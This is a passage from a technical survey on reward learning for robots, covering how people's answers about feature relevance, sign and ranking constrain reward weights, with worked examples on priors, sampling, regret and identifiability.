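In experiments with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies much better than Ng and Russell's method. This result is weak evidence about sparsity, because the true rewards were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so they were not sparse, and the Bayesian method used a uniform prior. Its advantage may have come largely from averaging over the posterior and allowing the expert to make mistakes.

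All of these priors treat the features alike. They say that few features matter, but not which. A person who names the relevant features supplies the missing part, by raising some inclusion probabilities and lowering others. To calculate how far, we need to know how reliably people name features. As an illustration, suppose that they name 90% of the relevant features and 20% of the irrelevant ones. If a feature has an inclusion probability of 0.5 and the person names it, this rises to

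0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If the person does not name it, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11. The general belief in sparsity sets the starting point, and it makes a large difference:

| Inclusion probability before the answer | If the person names the feature | If the person does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

If only one feature in ten is relevant, a feature that someone names as relevant is still probably irrelevant, because there are so many irrelevant ones to name by mistake.

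How the person is asked also matters. The rates above might suit someone who goes through a complete list, but someone answering from memory might name only 50% of the relevant features and 5% of the irrelevant ones. Starting from 0.5, the probability that a feature is relevant then rises to 0.91 if the person names it, but only falls to 0.34 if they don't, so setting all unnamed weights to zero would be a serious mistake.

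### Allowing for wrong answers

If a prior gives a weight vector zero probability, the posterior does too, whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Suppose the true weight is −0.5 but the person said it was positive. More data will push the posterior towards zero, the nearest value allowed, and the weights of correlated features may shift to account for part of the effect. A posterior concentrated just above zero is therefore a warning that the stated sign may be wrong.

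One remedy is to mix the constrained prior with the original one. If the mixture gives 90% to the half-normal and 10% to the full normal, the wrong sign has a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 against. To see how quickly data can reverse these odds, suppose the weight is either 1 or −1, and each comparison shows two trajectories that differ only in this feature, by one unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice that contradicts the stated sign divides the odds in its favor by e, about 2.7. After three such choices, and none the other way, the odds are roughly even. The same mixture works for a ranking, but it makes no distinction between swapping two nearly equal features and putting the most important one last.

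Under the Plackett–Luce model, people are most likely to misorder features of similar strength. The model assumes that a person picks the top feature with probability proportional to its strength, then picks each next one from those remaining in the same way. For reward features, the strength can be the feature's swing (the size of its weight times its range) raised to a power β. With three features whose swings are 4, 2 and 1 and β = 1, the correct ranking has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 38%, and the reverse ranking has probability 1/7 × 1/3 = 5%. Setting β to 2 raises the probability of the correct ranking to 61%. At β = 0 the ranking carries no information, and as β grows the model approaches the hard constraint.

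Under a Plackett–Luce model, a ranking also gives information about the size of the gaps between weights. The stated ranking is more probable when the weights are far apart than when they are nearly equal, so the posterior moves towards unequal weights. A hard constraint gives all weights inside the cone the same likelihood. The strength of the shift towards unequal weights depends on β, which a designer can estimate by asking people to rank the same features more than once. Repetition won't reveal systematic errors, though, such as a person misunderstanding the range of a feature in the same way each time.

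### Sampling from the constrained posterior

These posteriors rarely have a simple formula, so programs draw samples from them. Discarding draws that contradict an answer soon becomes too slow, because ten signs alone rule out all but one in 1,024 draws from a symmetric prior.

Gibbs sampling updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. If the constraint is θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ θ₃ ≥ 0, the program draws θ₂ from its conditional distribution restricted to the interval between θ₃ and θ₁, so every draw obeys the ranking. With normal data and a normal prior, that conditional distribution is a truncated normal, which is easy to sample. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model need an extra step. The method's weakness is that the weights limit how far each other can move. If all three are nearly equal, θ₂ can barely move, θ₁ can barely fall and θ₃ can barely rise.

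Hit-and-run sampling, which decision analysts use to draw weights uniformly from the allowed region, can change all the weights at once. Each step takes a line through the current point in a random direction and draws a new point from the part of the line inside the region. To sample from a posterior, it must draw that point with probability proportional to the posterior density along the line.

In inverse reinforcement learning, evaluating the likelihood of a single θ requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, therefore keeps the optimal policy for its current reward and revises it only when a proposed reward makes some other action better. Revising a policy usually takes far fewer steps than solving the problem from scratch. Their proof that the sampler converges quickly covers a uniform prior over a box but does not extend to arbitrary cones or spike-and-slab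 priors.

Sawtooth's method ties values that come out in the wrong order, and checking the pairs takes longer as the number of levels grows. In Orme's tests with random responses, the worst case, the constraints raised the running time from 0.4 to 0.9 hours for an attribute with 10 ordered levels, and from 1.5 to 15.4 hours for one with 30. Van Horn found that this method predicted as well as the others but had poor convergence diagnostics. That may be acceptable for forecasting sales, but a robot that chooses its questions based on its uncertainty also needs the spread of the posterior to be right.

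Approximating the posterior with a normal distribution partly undoes the sign constraint. A normal distribution with the half-normal's mean of 0.80 and standard deviation of 0.60 puts 9% of its probability on the wrong side of zero.

### Correlated features

Sparsity priors give odd results when two features nearly always change together. Suppose a laptop is always right next to a person, and the robot arm stays away from both in the demonstrations. The data can show that the two distance weights have a large sum, but not how to divide it. A Gaussian prior splits the sum evenly. A Laplace prior gives equal density to every split in which both weights have the same sign, so small accidents in the data determine the split. A spike-and-slab prior spreads probability over three explanations: only the laptop matters, only the person matters, or both do.

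If the three explanations fit equally well and each feature has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, both features have a posterior inclusion probability of 0.67. With a prior of 0.1, both posteriors are 0.53. A designer who looks at each probability separately might conclude that neither feature is clearly relevant, although in this example at least one of them certainly is.

Stated relevance is especially valuable here because more demonstrations of the same kind cannot show which feature matters. If the person names the laptop but not the human, the earlier 90% and 20% rates give inclusion probabilities of 0.98 for the laptop and 0.13 for the human. For the same reason, the data cannot correct a wrong answer until the robot encounters a laptop and a human in different places.

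Correlation between features also slows sampling. A Gibbs sampler that switches one feature on or off at a time must pass through "both" or "neither" to get from "laptop only" to "person only". The "neither" state fits the data badly, and a strongly sparse prior makes the "both" state improbable. Adding a move that swaps the two features lets the sampler go directly from one to the other.

### Relevance masks from language models

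Robotics researchers have recently begun to get relevance judgements from language models. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee near a person and a laptop. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or not. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward.

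This penalty closely resembles a sparsity prior. If the reward were linear and the noise were uniform between 0 and 1, as in the experiments, disturbing number j would change the reward by |θⱼ|/2 on average. The penalty would then be equivalent to a Laplace prior on the weights marked irrelevant, with no penalty on the others. The paper's reward model is a neural network, so the equivalence is only approximate. The paper also compares the penalty with a hard mask, which sets the irrelevant numbers to zero before the network receives them.

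The simulated users' preferences depended on five features, each of which could count for, against or not at all, giving 242 possible preferences. A baseline that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match the new method, and the hard mask needed up to 33% more. Both hard and soft masking beat the baseline when the masks were perfect. When the masks came from the language model, soft masking still beat the baseline, but hard masking did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, as one would expect from a constraint that data cannot undo.

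They also measured the masks' recall and precision directly. Recall is the share of relevant numbers that the language model marked as relevant, and precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

A second model, GPT-5, clarifies an instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path and inferring what the person meant. Hwang and colleagues say that this improves all the measures, but recall falls slightly. With a hard mask, missing a relevant feature does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one, because a missed feature can't be recovered. The clarification was right 76% of the time on average, but they trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds, which makes the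 results look somewhat better than they should.

On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, soft masking reduced regret relative to the baseline by 45% with masks from the language model and by 59% with perfect masks. The language model's imperfect judgements of relevance therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that perfect ones did.

### Relevance votes and better questions

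In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build an explicit prior over the weights. Their robot starts from demonstrations in which the person paid attention to some features and neglected others. It divides the features into three groups, using a method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The prior keeps what the robot has learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, is flat for neglected features, and is a normal distribution centred on zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the person to choose between two trajectories, picking the pair for which the answer should be most informative about the weights.

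The method asks a language model, GPT-5.2, ten times whether each feature is relevant. If most answers are no, the prior pulls the feature's weight towards zero, with a strength proportional to the share of no answers. The size of the majority makes little difference in practice, since six no answers give a standard deviation only 29% wider than ten do. Five give no pull at all. Repeated answers from the same model also tend to contain the same mistakes, so ten of them are much less informative than the judgements of ten independent people.

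The model is prompted to judge what a typical human would consider necessary, and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. Its answers distinguish between features, which a general belief in sparsity does not, but they will miss an unusual concern that this particular user could have stated.

In two simulated tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, the full prior improved on standard preference learning, raising the true reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues also tested a version that used only the irrelevance votes. It beat the standard method but not the full prior. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features.

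They then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. The informed prior significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. Each helped about equally on its own, and using both helped most. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features and told the participants which objectives to pursue. The study therefore measures how much correct relevance information helps, but does not test how well people or language models can supply it.

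Directing attention also had a drawback in the simulations. When the simulated person looked only at the one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers kept adding information about that feature but none about how to trade it off against the others.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to turn a person's instruction into numerical weights for a list of named concepts, then refines those weights using later comparisons. The weights encode sign, order and relevance together, but an instruction like "avoid busy roads" doesn't specify how many extra minutes the detour is worth. The system should therefore treat the proposed signs as more reliable than the proposed magnitudes.

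A feature's relevance can also depend on the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a stove, whose distance from the robot matters only when it is hot. If the person says the stove is irrelevant while it is cold, a prior that fixes its weight at zero will still apply when someone turns it on. Their method keeps the reward weights constant and learns how context changes each feature by asking in which of two states the robot respects that feature better. In simulation, it needed a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. In experiments where only one feature depended on context, they assumed that the user could say which.

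## How far importance answers narrow the plausible reward functions

Uncertainty about reward weights matters only when it changes what a robot does. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so it is more useful to count the behaviours that could still be best and work out how much regret picking the wrong one could cause.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. As with attribute weights, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal.

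A less obvious change, called potential shaping, also preserves them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀) over a whole path, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The total reward of every path from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of those paths stays the same.

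Some importance answers therefore have no effect on behaviour. Suppose the potential Φ is minus the distance to the destination, and one of the robot's features is progress, defined as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any weight on progress, even a negative one, gives the same optimal policies. If a person says that progress is good and matters more than comfort, the answer narrows the possible weights but doesn't change the robot's best route.

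*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment. The designer can choose a new long-run value for each state, then set the rewards so that each optimal action achieves that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount. For a robot that can always avoid people, once the penalty for a collision is large enough to make avoidance worthwhile, increasing it doesn't change the optimal policies. The exact size matters only if some risk of collision is unavoidable.

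Their framework also treats information about a reward as sufficient for a purpose if all reward functions that fit the information lead to the same result. When the information is a set of importance answers and the purpose is to choose between two options, this test is essentially the dominance check.

### One ranking, two choices

Suppose a robot wheelchair carries patients through a hospital and scores each route from 0 to 1 on distance from people, comfort and speed, where higher is better. A person ranks the swings in that order, from most to least important, so w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃. In one part of the building the robot can take route A, B or C, and in another it can take E or F.

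| Route | Distance from people | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The running totals of C's scores minus A's are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, so C is better for every weight vector that fits the ranking. Against B they are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, so B can win, but only when the three weights are nearly equal, and never by more than 0.033. By the winning-share formula, C beats B for 98.6% of the feasible weights.

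The same ranking says nothing useful about E and F. E's lead is

0.1(w₁ − w₂) − 0.2(w₂ − w₃),

so E is better only if distance is ahead of comfort by more than twice as much as comfort is ahead of speed. The ranking fixes the order of the weights but not the ratio of these gaps. Rank-order centroid weights do not help either, because they give the two routes exactly the same score.

The next table assumes uniformly distributed weights. The regrets are for taking the first route of each pair when the ranking is known.

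| Choice | First route wins, directions only | First route wins, with the ranking | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or A | 62.5% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| C or B | 40% | 98.6% | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| E or F | 55% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.017 |

A trip through both parts of the building has six possible combinations of routes, and each is best for some weights. The ranking rules out five sixths of the weights but only two of the six combinations. It is more useful than this count suggests, because two of the remaining four combinations use route B, which is rarely best and never by much. The only choice that still matters is between E and F, and the designer can settle it by asking the person which they prefer. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information reduces the ambiguity whenever each distinguishes some reward functions that the other cannot. The ranking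 and the single comparison complement each other in this way.

A ranking of features can also settle choices that a ranking of routes cannot. Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a lift works half the time, leading to route C when it works and to route A when it doesn't, while B is always available. Knowing that the person prefers C to B and B to A does not settle whether to try the lift. The feature ranking does settle it, because the lift's average scores are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.55, and B beats these for every weight vector that fits the ranking. If the lift works 80% of the time, trying it is better for 87.5% of those vectors, so the feature ranking no longer settles the choice.

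### Asking only about rewards that affect the policy

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to whole policies. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. The designer knows everything except the rewards, and has only a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each state-action pair.

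A policy's value is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. This value is linear in the unknown rewards, just as an option's value is linear in the weights, so the program can look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, as a decision analyst does for cars. There are too many rival policies to list, so the program starts with a few combinations of a rival policy and a reward function and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against those. It then searches for the combination that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until no combination gives the current policy more regret than those already listed.

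To reduce the regret, the program asks whether a particular reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of its current range. Regan and Boutilier suggest putting the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which people may find easier than judging a number. They compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about:

- The first picks the reward with the widest remaining range.
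- The second multiplies each width by how often the recommended policy, or its strongest rival, would collect that reward, and picks the largest product.

In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. The widest-range rule reduced this figure to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. Every answer cuts one range in half, so each question halves the volume of plausible reward functions under both rules. The second rule reduces regret faster because it selects questions about rewards that could change the policy.

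The result was similar in a more realistic problem, in which a manager divides computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations on average. The problem's structure helped, because a server never gets less value from having more resources.

These simulated users never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work. They warn that people may confuse an immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a patient may call speed important only because arriving late means missing an appointment. If the reward already penalizes lateness, a high weight on speed would count the same concern twice.

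### Asking for the reason behind a choice

In 2018, Basu and colleagues tested whether a robot learns faster if people also name the feature most responsible for each choice. They simulated 20 different true rewards over seven driving features and allowed up to 40 queries. Feature answers led to significantly lower regret than comparisons alone, with both perfect and error-prone simulated users. Ten people then answered 20 queries of each type and judged the two resulting driving styles in ten new environments. They chose the style learned with feature answers 74% of the time. However, each feature query collected two answers, so that style was learned from more answers. A feature answer also applies to only one comparison, not to importance in general. A person who cares most about distance from other cars may still name speed if both trajectories keep the same distance.

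Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, add two kinds of information to a comparison. In a mushroom-collecting game, a person first says which of two mushrooms is better. They then say which they prefer on each feature, such as colour, which is close to a sign answer. They also describe which features mattered for the choice. The program treats unmentioned features as irrelevant and creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two mushrooms while keeping the same winner.

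For example, suppose a person prefers a mushroom with scores (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, which might be poison. The program adds the comparison (0, 2) against (10, 1), with the first mushroom again the winner. With a linear reward and no errors, the two comparisons together require

−10θ₁ > |θ₂|.

So poison must be bad, but the second feature's weight can still be almost ten times as large in magnitude. In general, these swaps require the combined advantage on the mentioned features to exceed the total size of the differences on all the others. This condition is weaker than setting the unmentioned weights to zero, and it fits what the person said better, since a feature may have been unimportant to the choice only because the two mushrooms hardly differed on it.

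With six features and simulated answers, the full method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone did from the same number of mushroom pairs. Its advantage was largest when only one feature affected the reward. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features. Each kind of extra information also helped on its own.

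Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, with 12 answering each type of query, and again found the largest gains for rewards that depended on few features. Participants who had to compare the mushrooms on every feature found it harder and took longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms. Also describing what mattered made no significant difference to effort, though groups of 12 are too small to rule one out. Participants received the reward functions and training in how to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study shows that people can communicate weights they have been told, which is easier than reporting their own.

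### The gain over an equal number of comparisons

Extra answers usually help, so a fair test should also account for the effort they take. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues come close to such a test in their work on features whose importance depends on context. Before learning any preferences, their method used 100 questions about how context affects a single feature, while the competing methods used the same number of ordinary preference questions. After another 5 to 10 preference questions, their method was up to 15% more accurate than the best competitor.

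Part of this gain came from knowing which feature to ask about. Only one of the three features depended on context, and the method used all 100 questions on it because the researchers assumed that a user could identify it. When all three features depended on context and the method divided 300 questions among them, its lead was smaller. An answer that identifies which feature to ask about can therefore be valuable even if it gives no information about the size of a weight.

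The informed prior of Merker and colleagues improved on standard preference learning without requiring more answers from the person. Another baseline asked about the features that the demonstrations had neglected but kept the original beliefs about the weights. It did worse than the informed prior, so asking about the right features was not enough while misleading evidence about them remained.

The prior can also do harm when it misclassifies a feature. If it treats a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good evidence, and the robot has a worse reward function until the comparisons replace that evidence. In the user study, telling people which feature to consider made the questions easier and reduced the perceived workload, but participants did not significantly prefer being told. One participant liked balancing the features instead.

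Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct what a model infers from their choices. A language model first writes reasons for choosing various options and groups them into named dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film. After each choice, participants see statements about what it suggests they like or dislike. In one version they keep or remove each statement, and in the other they can change its strength, on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages the responses on each dimension to get provisional weights θ̄, then finds the weights θ that minimise

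prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The last term works like a normal prior centred on what the person has said, and μ determines how strongly it counts. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than to random ones, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles, though this may be partly because they helped to write them.

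The comparison holds the number of choices constant, but the corrections take additional time. The wording also raises the old problem of ranges, because the strength of each initial statement depends on how far apart the two options are on that dimension, not on how much the person cares about it. Someone who picks a very emotional film over a very unemotional one might see a statement that they "love" emotional films when they only slightly prefer them. In the first version, they must either accept the exaggeration or discard a statement whose direction is right, while the second version lets them correct it.

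None of these experiments tests one general ranking of the features against as many comparisons as a person could answer in the same time. Which method is better probably depends on how many choices the robot will face. For a single choice between E and F, the designer should ask about E and F directly. A ranking takes more effort but applies to every later route.

### Missing features

A ranking of the listed features says nothing about a feature that nobody listed. Suppose route C crosses a wet floor and route A does not, but the robot has no feature for wet floors. Among the listed features, C's smallest possible lead over A is 0.1. If avoiding wet floors deserves a share u of the total weight, and A is better by the full swing, A overtakes C in the worst case when

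u > 0.1(1 − u),

which means that u exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With rank-order centroid weights on the listed features, the missing one would need about 35% of the total. The ranking still constrains how the listed features trade off against each other, and the size of the lead shows how important a missing feature would have to be to change the choice.

Combining the ranking with behaviour can also reveal a missing feature. If a person says that speed is good but keeps choosing slower routes that are no better on the other listed features, the stated sign may be wrong, or the slower routes may have an advantage that the robot does not measure. An open question about what else matters can identify that advantage, if the designer can add a new feature. The descriptions in Peng and colleagues' flight task could not reveal a missing feature, because GPT-4 only matched them to eight existing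 ones.

An automatically generated list reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that their named dimensions account for 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for language model answers. The dimensions could therefore miss many features that affect people's preferences. The figures do not measure how much of those preferences the dimensions miss, because much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to the choices.

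Demonstrations may also provide no evidence about a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models the effect of feature i on a demonstration as βᵢθᵢφᵢ, where βᵢ measures how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of the weight θᵢ fits the data equally well, so the robot cannot distinguish indifference from inattention. If the person says that distance from the laptop matters, the robot can rule out indifference. If they add that more distance is better, the robot also learns the sign of the weight. It still needs further demonstrations or comparisons to learn the weight's size.

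### Importance that changes with context

Distance from people may matter a lot during visiting hours and very little in an empty corridor at night. Suppose the weights stay the same, but each difference in distance counts only a fraction c as much at night as it does by day. C's running totals against A become 0.9c, 0.9c + 0.3 and 0.9c − 0.6, so C is still better for every weight vector that fits the daytime ranking as long as c is at least two thirds. If c is smaller, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether C or A is better.

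Forsey-Smerek and colleagues handle this by replacing each feature with a calibrated version, φ′(φ, s), which depends on both the original feature and the rest of the situation s. The ranking then applies to the calibrated features, and the person does not have to repeat it for each context. The ranking still constrains the trade-offs between features, but separate answers are needed to determine how much each feature counts in a given situation.

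These answers vary between people. In a study with 12 participants, half wanted roughly the same relationship between the sharpness of a utensil and the robot's distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. For distance from a stove, seven of the 12 broadly agreed. A designer can therefore start from a common pattern, but should check it with each user. Participants' ratings of the learned features improved with more questions, but levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature. The method sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant in a given context.

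### Non-linear rewards

If patients gain nothing from distance beyond a safe level of 0.6, route C's distance score of 1 is worth no more than B's 0.6. B then matches C on distance and beats it on comfort and speed, so B is better under any positive weights. This nonlinearity in the value of a single feature would reduce C's share from 98.6% to zero. The sign answers remain correct, because more distance is still never worse, and a route at least as good on every feature still cannot be worse overall.

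The designer can fix this example by rescoring distance so that equal steps have equal value. The reward is then additive again, though the person may have to rank the features again because the swing on distance has changed. Interactions between features are harder to handle. If the person likes speed on smooth floors but dislikes it on rough ones, speed has no single weight to rank, since even its sign depends on the floor. An importance answer then constrains the reward only in the situations the person had in mind.

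Some preferences may not divide into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but does not otherwise care about the size, colour or bounciness of balls. Asking this person to rank those features would reveal little about the choice, but asking them to compare the two balls directly would still be informative.

### Correlated features

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can identify the weights only along directions that change the difference in reward between the options. The laptop that was always next to a person was one example of this limit.

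Suppose crowded corridors in the hospital are always equally uncomfortable, and comparisons show only that speed has a weight of 0.2 and that distance and comfort together have 0.8. Without a ranking, the weight of distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and C beats B only if that weight exceeds 0.32. The ranking says that distance has at least as much weight as comfort, and comfort at least as much as speed, so the weight of distance must be between 0.4 and 0.6. C is then certainly better than B, which neither the comparisons nor the ranking could establish alone. But E beats F only if the weight of distance exceeds 0.5, so the ranking doesn't settle that choice. To settle it, the robot needs a comparison in which distance and comfort don't change together.

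### Situations the person did not have in mind

People answer questions about importance with particular situations in mind, and the swings may be different elsewhere. Suppose a person ranked distance above speed in a hospital where the fastest route saved one minute. The robot then moves to a larger site where the fastest route saves three minutes but the range of distances is the same. If each minute is worth the same, the weight of the speed swing triples relative to distance. The constraint w₁ ≥ w₃ becomes w₁ ≥ w₃/3, which keeps three quarters of the possible weights instead of half. The designer can only convert the old answer correctly if they recorded the original ranges.

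A change in the effects of actions can be worse for rewards learned from behaviour. Suppose a turn in the first building leads to a dry floor half the time and a wet floor otherwise, and demonstrations reveal only that its average reward is 1. The rewards for dry and wet floors could be 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or −1 and 3. If the same turn always leads to a wet floor in a second building, its reward there would be 1, −1 or 3 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can imply any expected reward in the new environment.

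The proof allows the reward to depend in any way on the state that an action leads to. A linear reward on a few features has much less freedom, because the same weights apply in both buildings. Importance answers limit it further. If the person says that wet floors are worse than dry ones, that answer rules out the third possibility, and the turn's reward in the second building can be at most 1. It could still be far below that, so the robot would need a bound on how bad wet floors are to decide whether to take a detour.
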